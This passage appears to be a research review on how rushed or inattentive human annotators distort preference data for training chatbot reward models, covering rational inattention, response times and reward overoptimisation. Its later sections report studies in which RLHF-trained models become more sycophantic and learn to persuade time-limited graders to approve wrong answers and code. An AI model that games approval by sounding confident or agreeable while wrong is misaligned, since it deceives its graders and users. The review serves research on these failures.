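In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less, although a wrong answer can do more harm than a refusal.

The researchers then told the chatbots to write either cautiously or assertively, without telling the crowd workers who annotated the answers. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

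Overall ratings rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, though they concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied whether people prefer answers that tell users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer the annotator had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%. Annotators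 also favoured truthful answers.

In a second test, crowd workers compared two answers to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed persuasively. The workers couldn't use the internet or check facts in other ways. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Because they were judging replies to someone else, a shortage of information can explain their choices more easily than a wish to be flattered.

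*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved agreement from flattery by using a language model to grade both how far an answer agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is sound. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched human ones about 92% of the time. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena (a public website where visitors compare two models' answers) and to Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

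| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The gaps are small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that they are often largest where agreement is appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap was larger when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships (23.4 points) than when they made valid factual claims (14.2 points). For the same kind of invalid claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much annotators reward flattery seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do.

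### Length

A preference for longer answers is harder to judge, because a longer answer is often better. Annotators in *JudgmentBench* (2026) usually preferred the answers designed to be better, which were also longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the weaker answer to make it the longer one. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the original preference above chance. If annotators had picked the better answer 80% of the time, that would be about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance. The researchers warn that this need not be a bias, since extra length may be part of what makes an answer good.

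The effect of length looks smaller in ordinary preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer on average, and that length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Some of the effect may also reflect taste. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length influenced what participants rewarded more than any other feature, although the survey of their priorities did not mention it. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

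Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues gave some annotators less time than others. Their experiments therefore identify cues that sway annotators but don't measure how much more a hurried annotator relies on them.

### Rational inattention

Economists have a theory of how people ration their attention. Rational inattention means choosing how much information to take in by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the cost of the attention it requires. Someone who behaves this way maximises

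expected payoff − κ × information

where κ (kappa) is the cost of each unit of information. When information is expensive, the person falls back on whatever they would usually choose.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies this idea to comparisons of chatbot answers. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing answer A divided by the probability of choosing answer B:

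log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the true difference in value, the one the annotator would find after considering everything relevant. The attention β multiplies that difference and equals 1/κ in the theory. The default η is a tendency to choose A whatever its value, for instance because it is longer. Rational inattention yields this formula exactly only under certain conditions, so Xing treats it as a working assumption.

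If there is no default and attention is the same in every comparison, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with β as its rationality parameter. Xing lets β vary from one comparison to the next. A time limit could easily make it vary, because an annotator with three minutes can read two short answers properly but only skim two long ones.

### Hidden and close differences

Annotators can split almost evenly between two answers for different reasons. The answers may be nearly equally good, or one may recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine near the end, and few annotators read that far. The table applies when annotators have no default answer.

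| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden difference | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Close difference | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Large difference, seen clearly | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

A reward model that assumes β = 1 will learn a difference of 0.1 for both of the first two pairs. That is correct for the close pair, where a wrong choice matters little. But it is only a twentieth of the true difference for the hidden pair, so the chatbot will get almost no signal to avoid the dangerous dose.

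When annotators pay little attention to the dose, adding more labels improves accuracy only slowly. With full attention on the dose, a majority of three annotators picks the better answer 96% of the time. With attention at 0.05, it takes about 1,100 annotators to reach 95%. Xing proves that the information in each label falls with the square of attention, so halving attention on a near-even comparison removes about three-quarters of it.

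Even 1,100 annotators won't help if they share a default, such as favoring the longer answer. Suppose the dangerous answer is longer, and its length adds 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing it. The log-odds of choosing the safe answer are then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so only 45% choose it. With attention at 1, 85% would still choose the safe answer despite the same default.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

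Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even when there is no default and most annotators choose correctly in every comparison. In Xing's example, three answers have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The table shows one version of the example, and its last column gives the preferences that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts if annotators compare each pair equally often.

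| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Choose the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.2% |

The fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. If annotators compare each pair 1,000 times, A wins 525 times against B and 525 against C, for a total of 1,050. B wins 475 times against A and 622 against C, for a total of 1,097. B ranks higher because annotators can easily see its advantage over C, while A's larger advantage over C is hidden.

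No set of scores can fit these choices exactly. If A beats B by 0.1 in log-odds and B beats C by 0.5, then A ought to beat C by 0.6, but the observed figure is 0.1. Xing uses the term "cyclic" for the part of the data that no scores can reproduce, because it appears when you add the log-odds around a loop from A to B to C and back to A. If attention were the same for every pair, the sum would be zero and the ranking would be right.

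A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem. In this example, one could recover the correct order from the three majorities only by assuming that there are no defaults. Even then, the spacing would remain unknown, since true values of 10, 9.9 and 0 could produce the same choices with different levels of attention. Xing proves that if defaults are also possible, any set of values can fit the data. To tell the possible sets apart, a developer needs information about the annotators' attention or defaults as well as their choices.

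### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

The three-answer example is invented, so Xing looked for cyclic preferences in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. The items compared are whole chatbots, not single answers. Removing ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots.

Chance alone produces some cycles, because each pair has a limited number of votes. Xing therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the real log-odds, compared with 2.5% on average in the simulations (p = 0.008). The result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

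A single score per chatbot probably doesn't describe these votes fully, although it comes close. Limited attention is one possible reason, and differences between users' tasks are another. Suppose a third of users ask about coding and rank three chatbots, from best to worst, X, Y, Z. Another third want help with writing and rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest ask about mathematics and rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, even if everyone reads every word.

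Xing acknowledges that combining different prompts and voters could produce cycles, and that the analysis covers only the pairs the website selected. An older experiment that Xing reanalysed gives some evidence that people differ in how reliably they choose. In it, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the same difference shifted the log-odds of their choices up to six times as much for some people as for others. Some of that variation could come from eyesight, and judging angles is very different from reading chatbot answers. A better test would give annotators different amounts of time for the same answers and check whether the cycles shrink when they have more.

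### When there is no settled preference

Xing's formula assumes that a true difference exists for the annotator to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that for some labels there may be no such difference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers, which he called non-attitudes, when asked the same political question months apart. Other research suggests that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

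Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rate similar items in two datasets that use a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, the same person's ratings of very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

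Of 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to identical content, 25 were classed as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The classification was based partly on the content itself. A greeting, for instance, was treated as giving nobody a basis for a preference. The counts are therefore not independent evidence of what people were thinking.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any other annotators instead would also change some verdicts, because a smaller group gives a less stable majority.

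Inattention could also explain much of this. Suppose careful annotators give a set of dangerous prompts 80 points on average. Someone who rates four in ten of those prompts at random will average 68, and will also look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and depends on wording and content. That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a person can pass an occasional check and still skim most items.

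Developers may help people who skimmed by giving them more time, but extra time can't reveal a preference that a person doesn't have.

### How often people repeat their choices

Asking the same person twice is a simple way to find unstable preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated some comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

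| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |

With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and the true margin is larger because only ten people made all the comparisons. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still left out the slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model. If slight preferences are simply weaker, leaving them out discards useful information about which answers are close.

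If we ignore the option of calling the answers equal, two different situations would produce 68% agreement. Everyone might choose their favoured answer 80% of the time on every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or people might always choose the same answer on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two, because both predict three identical choices 52% of the time. Labels from the first situation would carry some information about people's preferences on every pair, whereas 64% of those from the second would carry none.

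### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues, who lower β for choices that probably reflect a cognitive bias, have a language model act as a judge and estimate the probability D that a particular choice was biased. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ (theta) is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like an on-off switch.

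The researchers used two existing collections of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information). BRU has 205 questions, and CogBias has about 30,000. For each question, they paired the correct answer with the answer a biased person would give. By default, their simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

With three biased choices for every correct one, the reward model learns to prefer the correct answer only if the β of a correct choice is more than three times that of a biased one. Because the formula is steep, this condition is easily met whenever the D values of the correct and biased choices are clearly on opposite sides of the threshold. The table shows how often the chatbot gave the correct answer on CogBias after training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

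| Biased choices for each correct one | Fixed β | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the chatbot trained with adjusted β scored 49%, compared with about 10% for the one trained with fixed β, though the test had only 21 questions. In both collections, the chatbot only had to answer A or B, which is much simpler than writing a long reply.

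The first row of the table shows that the improvement comes from the judge. When half the simulated choices are right and half are wrong, they contain no information about which answer is correct. The chatbot still reached 83%, close to the judge's 82% accuracy at telling which answer was the biased one. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it tended to get them backwards. For the four biases on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the method improved the chatbot's score by no more than one point.

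When the researchers removed the judge's information about which answer was biased, leaving only the information that the question tempts people into error, accuracy on a BRU test fell from 55% to 9%. A developer who lowers β equally for every hurried comparison would have the same problem. If hurried annotators choose the wrong answer three times out of four, giving all their choices less weight still leaves the wrong answer ahead, unless the dataset also includes choices by people who had more time.

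### When the judge overrules a legitimate preference

Many comparisons between chatbot replies have no correct answer, unlike the questions in BRU and CogBias. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the shorter of two replies because it answers the question without padding. If the judge mistakes this preference for laziness, it might assign D = 0.5 to those choices and D = 0.3 to the choices of the other 30%. With the CogBias settings, the minority's choices then get a β about 20 times as large. Although the method can't reverse any individual choice, this difference in weight is enough to overturn the majority, and the reward model learns that the longer reply is better.

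Judge models are also biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that both reward models and language models acting as judges depart substantially from human preferences, and that the judges depart most on length and vagueness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to the participants' personal information predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Automatic evaluators also favoured the personalised answers substantially more often than the participants did. A judge that treats agreement with the user as a sign of bias would make a different mistake, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people often prefer agreement when the user is right.

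Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argue that their method applies only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. That limit is reasonable for the Linda problem but hard to enforce when a judge scores thousands of ordinary conversations. Before reducing β, a developer could return a sample of the suspect comparisons to the same annotators with more time and help with checking facts. If the annotators change their minds, the judge's assessment was probably right. If they keep choosing the shorter reply after reading both carefully, the developer has good reason to count their choice in full.

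## Response times as a measure of how strong a preference is

A choice between two chatbot answers records which one the annotator preferred, but not by how much. Developers can ask annotators to rate how strong each preference is, but that takes extra work and the ratings are noisy. Response times are easier to collect, and people generally decide faster when one option seems much better to them.

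### Calculating strength from choices and times

In the drift-diffusion model, the drift v is the strength of a preference and a is the evidence threshold. Suppose many people with the same preference compare A and B, and count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The model's formulas give a mean choice of tanh(va) and a mean decision time of (a / v) × tanh(va). Dividing the first by the second leaves

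mean choice / mean decision time = v / a

The table shows three preferences for A, all with a threshold of 1.

| Strength v | Choose A | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.762 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.25 | 4 |

A developer who recorded only choices would need about 2,500 answers to each comparison to tell the last two preferences apart, meaning that the expected difference reaches twice its standard error. If the developer also recorded response times, about 30 answers to each would be enough.

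Sawarni and colleagues prove a general version of this for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. As the true preferences get stronger, the variance of the estimates grows exponentially if the model learns from choices alone, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. The proof assumes that people's choices and response times follow the drift-diffusion model, so only data from real people can show whether the advantage exists in practice.

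### How much a response time reveals

The clearest human evidence comes from a task with a right answer, in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. In the 31,854 comparisons Xing analysed, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Xing measured how much information each response provided in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A single choice provided 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. A single response time provided far more information about the size, 0.035 bits, but it would still take at least 29 response times to add up to one bit. Response times can therefore improve estimates across a large dataset, but they provide little information about how strong any one preference is.

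Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish two nearly equal answers from two with a large but hidden difference. The experiment doesn't test this, because the bars were always visible. In the drift-diffusion model, an annotator who gets little evidence from a hidden difference decides slowly, as if the answers were nearly equal. An annotator who misses the difference and immediately picks the longer answer would seem to have a strong preference for it.

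### Training a reward model on times

In most preference datasets, each pair of answers gets only one label or a few, so a developer can't calculate a separate ratio for each pair. Sawarni and colleagues instead train a reward model in two steps:

1. They train a rough reward model on the choices alone, and a second model to predict the mean decision time t for each pair.
2. They train the final reward model so that its difference in score, multiplied by t, comes as close as possible to the recorded choice minus a correction. The correction is (T − t) × r₀, where T is the actual time and r₀ is the rough model's difference in score.

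The correction helps because the predicted times will contain errors. Suppose the true difference is 1, the threshold is 1 and the predicted mean time is 10% too high. Without the correction, the estimated difference is 9% too low. With it, the estimate is 0.9% too high even if r₀ is also 10% too high, because the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and r₀.

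Sawarni and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that a small mistake about reading time does little harm. If the developer subtracts too little reading time, the recorded and predicted times are both too long by the same amount, so the correction averages zero and removes none of the error.

They tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of images generated from text prompts. They simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, using image values from an existing model called PickScore. The reward model trained on both choices and response times estimated these values more accurately than one trained on choices alone, and it picked better images.

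In another simulation, the developer did not know the threshold. Using response times with the correction reduced the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 when the threshold was 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when it was 2.5. These results show that the method works when people behave exactly as the model assumes, but the simulations used no human response times.

### Annotators who want different things

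The ratio of mean choice to mean response time also assumes that everyone has the same preference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A with a strength of 1, and 30% prefer B with a strength of 3. The average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, slightly in favour of B. But A gets 62% of the choices, and the ratio is 0.37, which is also in favour of A.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues solve this problem by giving faster choices more weight. With a threshold of 1, a choice made at time 0.1 gets a weight of about 9, one at time 0.5 about 1, and one at time 1 gets 0.16. They prove that, for any mix of annotators, the expected average of the weighted choices equals the average preference, which is −0.2 in this example.

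They also show how to estimate an unknown threshold from the times. As the dataset grows, the combined method approaches the true average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. But the proof assumes that all annotators share a threshold, which is unlikely if some are in more of a hurry than others. The weights also make the method sensitive to careless clicks, since one at time 0.1 counts as much as nine considered choices at 0.5.

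Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged these estimates, then tried to recover the average from anonymous responses. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match (cosine similarity), their method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 responses. Using choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement.

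Response times made a larger difference when Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data. They used an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 examples from these new people, a version of the language model GPT-2 predicted further choices with 70.5% accuracy if the examples included response times and 63.1% if they didn't. With four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%.

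Sun and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer, a simple form of the neural network used in language models, can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. This is a limit of that network, since ordinary logistic regression could learn one person's preferences, up to a common scale, from unlimited choices by that person. In a simulation, adding response times raised the simple network's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 78.3% to 89.1%, but lowered it on familiar kinds from 93.6% to 87.8%.

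### Why the times failed for chatbot answers

Comparing chatbot answers takes more reading than choosing between foods or sums of money. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot answers. The method uses only the order of the times. If an annotator made one choice faster than another, the reward model learns to assign a larger difference in score between the two answers in the faster choice.

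In simulations, this method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model. It performed poorly on MultiPref, and Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in that dataset. The method worked when they replaced response time with agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair, improving the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. However, measuring agreement is expensive because it requires several labels for every pair.

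Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the task itself may have hidden the link between response time and preference strength. Annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the answers on several qualities and give reasons, all of which lengthened the recorded times.

Differences in reading time may also hide how decision time varies with preference strength. Suppose reading takes 60 seconds, and deciding takes another 7.6 seconds for a preference of strength 1 and 3.3 seconds for one of strength 3. At four words per second, 20 extra words add 5 seconds, which is more than the 4.3-second difference between the two decision times.

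Skimming shortens response times and makes an annotator look decisive, while interruptions lengthen them and make an annotator look undecided. If one annotator in a hundred takes ten minutes and the others average 7.6 seconds, the mean rises to 13.5 seconds and the estimated strength of the preference falls by 44%. Ranking the times limits the effect of a single long interruption but can't identify a skimmed answer.

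Some annotators are also usually faster than others. This probably doesn't explain the result on MultiPref, because Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. But an annotator's pace can change during a session as they get tired or more practised.

### What a deadline does to the estimates

None of these studies compared people with and without a deadline, but the drift-diffusion model can predict the effect of one. The table gives the ratio of mean choice to mean time for two preferences under different rules. The threshold is 1 except in the last row.

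| Rule | True strength 1 | True strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Software records any time above 1 as 1 | 1.23 | 3.01 |
| Software discards answers that take longer than 1 | 1.54 | 3.07 |
| Undecided people pick at random at time 1 | 0.93 | 2.99 |
| No cutoff, but people hurry (threshold 0.5) | 2.00 | 6.00 |

Discarding slow answers mostly affects the weaker preference, because 25% of its decisions take longer than 1, compared with 1% for the stronger preference. In the model, slow choices between the same two options are as accurate as fast ones, so discarding them shortens the mean time without changing the mean choice. This makes the weaker preference look stronger than it is, and the stronger preference appears only twice as strong as the weaker one instead of three times. Outlier's expired tasks could have this effect if the platform kept no record of the unfinished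 answers.

The last row shows a different problem. A lower threshold raises the ratio even though people's preferences haven't changed. A developer who pools hurried and unhurried batches would therefore take the hurried choices to reflect the strongest preferences. A reward model trained on choices alone, by contrast, underestimates how strong hurried people's preferences are.

Multiplying the two estimates can cancel their errors. For the hurried annotators with a true strength of 1, the choices alone give va = 0.5 and the ratio gives v / a = 2. Their product is v² = 1, so v = 1 and a = 0.5. This requires many answers collected under the same time pressure, and it becomes unreliable when the choices are nearly unanimous, because va is then hard to estimate.

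### What an annotation project would need

To use response times, a project would have to time the decision separately from the rest of the task, for example by recording the choice before asking for ratings or reasons. Because people start deciding while they read, the project should still compare times only between texts of similar length and difficulty. It would also need to record when annotators leave the page and whether they have looked at both answers in full.

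Each annotator would have to complete enough comparisons to establish their usual speed. Some of these comparisons should have a known difference in quality, for example between a correct answer and copies of it with one or several planted errors. If an annotator doesn't respond faster as the difference grows, their times aren't a useful measure of how strong their preferences are. Time limits and pay rules should stay the same throughout, and the limits should be long enough that almost nobody reaches them. The dataset should mark any comparisons that timed out.

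The developer could then train one reward model with the real times and another with each annotator's times shuffled among their comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues used shuffled times as a check in their simulations. The developer should use the times only if the model with the real times predicts new choices better than both the shuffled version and a model trained on choices alone.

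## Time-limited graders and models trained for approval

Training a chatbot to score highly on a reward model can turn a small error in the scores into a large change in the chatbot's answers. The reward model learns what graders approve, so the chatbot produces more answers of that kind, including the kinds of wrong answer that graders tend to miss.

### How training enlarges a small error

Suppose 50% of a chatbot's answers to certain hard questions are correct but cautious, 30% are wrong but confident, and 20% are wrong and cautious. The reward model adds up points for two features. Confidence is easy to notice and earns 1 point. Correctness earns 2 points if the graders had time to check the answers, but only 0.5 if they hurried.

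In the standard theory, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(s × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The optimisation strength s is 1/λ, where λ is the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The same rule applies to the comforting answers that strained raters might favour.

| Optimisation strength s | Correct answers, patient graders | Correct answers, hurried graders | Wrong but confident answers, hurried graders |
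|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 78% | 45% | 44% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% | 59% |
| 4 | 99% | 18% | 81% |

A hurried grader prefers the wrong, confident answer to the correct, cautious one 62% of the time. After strong optimisation, the chatbot gives the wrong, confident answer more than four times as often as the correct one. Its average score rises from 0.55 to 0.90, so a developer who watches only the score will think training is going well.

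The outcome also depends on what else the chatbot can write. Suppose a tenth of its correct answers are also confident. The hurried graders' reward model gives these 1.5 points, more than any other answer. The share of correct answers now dips to 48% at s = 2 but reaches 59% at s = 4. Even a poor reward model can improve a chatbot if the answers it scores highest happen to be correct.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this theory to work out when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that light optimisation makes any behaviour more common if answers that show it score higher on average than those that don't. In the first version of the example, wrong answers become more common because their scores from the hurried graders' reward model average 0.6, while those of correct answers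 average 0.5. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages, which is why the confident correct answers eventually dominate in the second version.

The gap in scores comes from the graders' choices. If those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives agreeing answers higher scores on average when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. Suppose graders choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer contains dangerous advice. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so correcting answers get higher scores on average even though graders slightly prefer agreement in most pairs. If hurried graders overlook the danger and choose the agreeing answer in the tenth pair 40% of the time, the average rises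 to +0.14, and training makes agreement more common.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it, and rarer on the others. This supports the predicted mechanism, but the experiment didn't measure how long the people whose choices trained the reward models had spent on each decision.

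The researchers propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop training from making them more common. They derive the size of this penalty but don't test it in training. In the invented example, the equivalent penalty at s = 4 would be 0.375 points off every wrong answer, which would bring correct answers back to 50%. But the developer would need to know which answers were wrong, which the hurried graders failed to notice.

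### Optimising an imperfect score

Researchers measured the danger of relying on an imperfect score before anyone tested it on hurried graders. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed. They treated its scores as the truth, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and measured how the gold score changed.

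The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it closely followed the formula

gold score = d × (u − w × d)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original chatbot's, and u and w are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = u / 2w, and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and found that it also predicted the results with up to 60,000. Training the reward models on more comparisons improved the results and reduced this decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models learned almost nothing.

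Random error alone wouldn't normally produce the fall. If the smaller model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both vary equally, then the true score keeps rising, by half as much as the measured score. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed true scores with noise that is either normal or small. The fall they observed therefore needs another cause, such as a consistent mistake by the reward model on unusual answers. Careless grading can't have been the cause, because the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher.

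Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended this work to the number of comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows. Improvement therefore grows slowly as data is added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

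They also tested noisy labels by drawing each choice from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always marking the better answer as preferred. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The improvement still followed the same pattern, though slightly less closely, which is encouraging for a developer whose graders make many random errors. But a language model supplied the labels here too, and each error was independent of the others, whereas Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under strain share a bias.

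### An experiment with real graders

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model trained for approval also gets better at convincing people when it is wrong. They used Llama 2 for reading comprehension and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, both small models with about seven billion parameters.

In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

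For the reading task, the researchers used 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience graded the programs, with ten minutes for each program and the option of running it on their own tests. All the graders had passed a training stage, which 10 of the 45 people first hired for reading and 10 of the 20 hired for programming did not. Graders earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

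Wen and colleagues trained models with three different rewards. One reading model learned from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, graders wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward imitated the graders' checks.

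| Training reward | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column gives the false-positive rate, which the researchers calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Harder questions therefore don't explain the increase.

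With the first reward, graders ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin, and a majority vote would then be wrong even more often. If five graders judged each wrong answer independently, and every wrong answer were equally convincing, a majority would approve 33% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after.

Between 71% and 90% of the graders, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. The graders also didn't put in less effort. The reading graders used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programming graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

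When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

### Did the time limit cause the errors?

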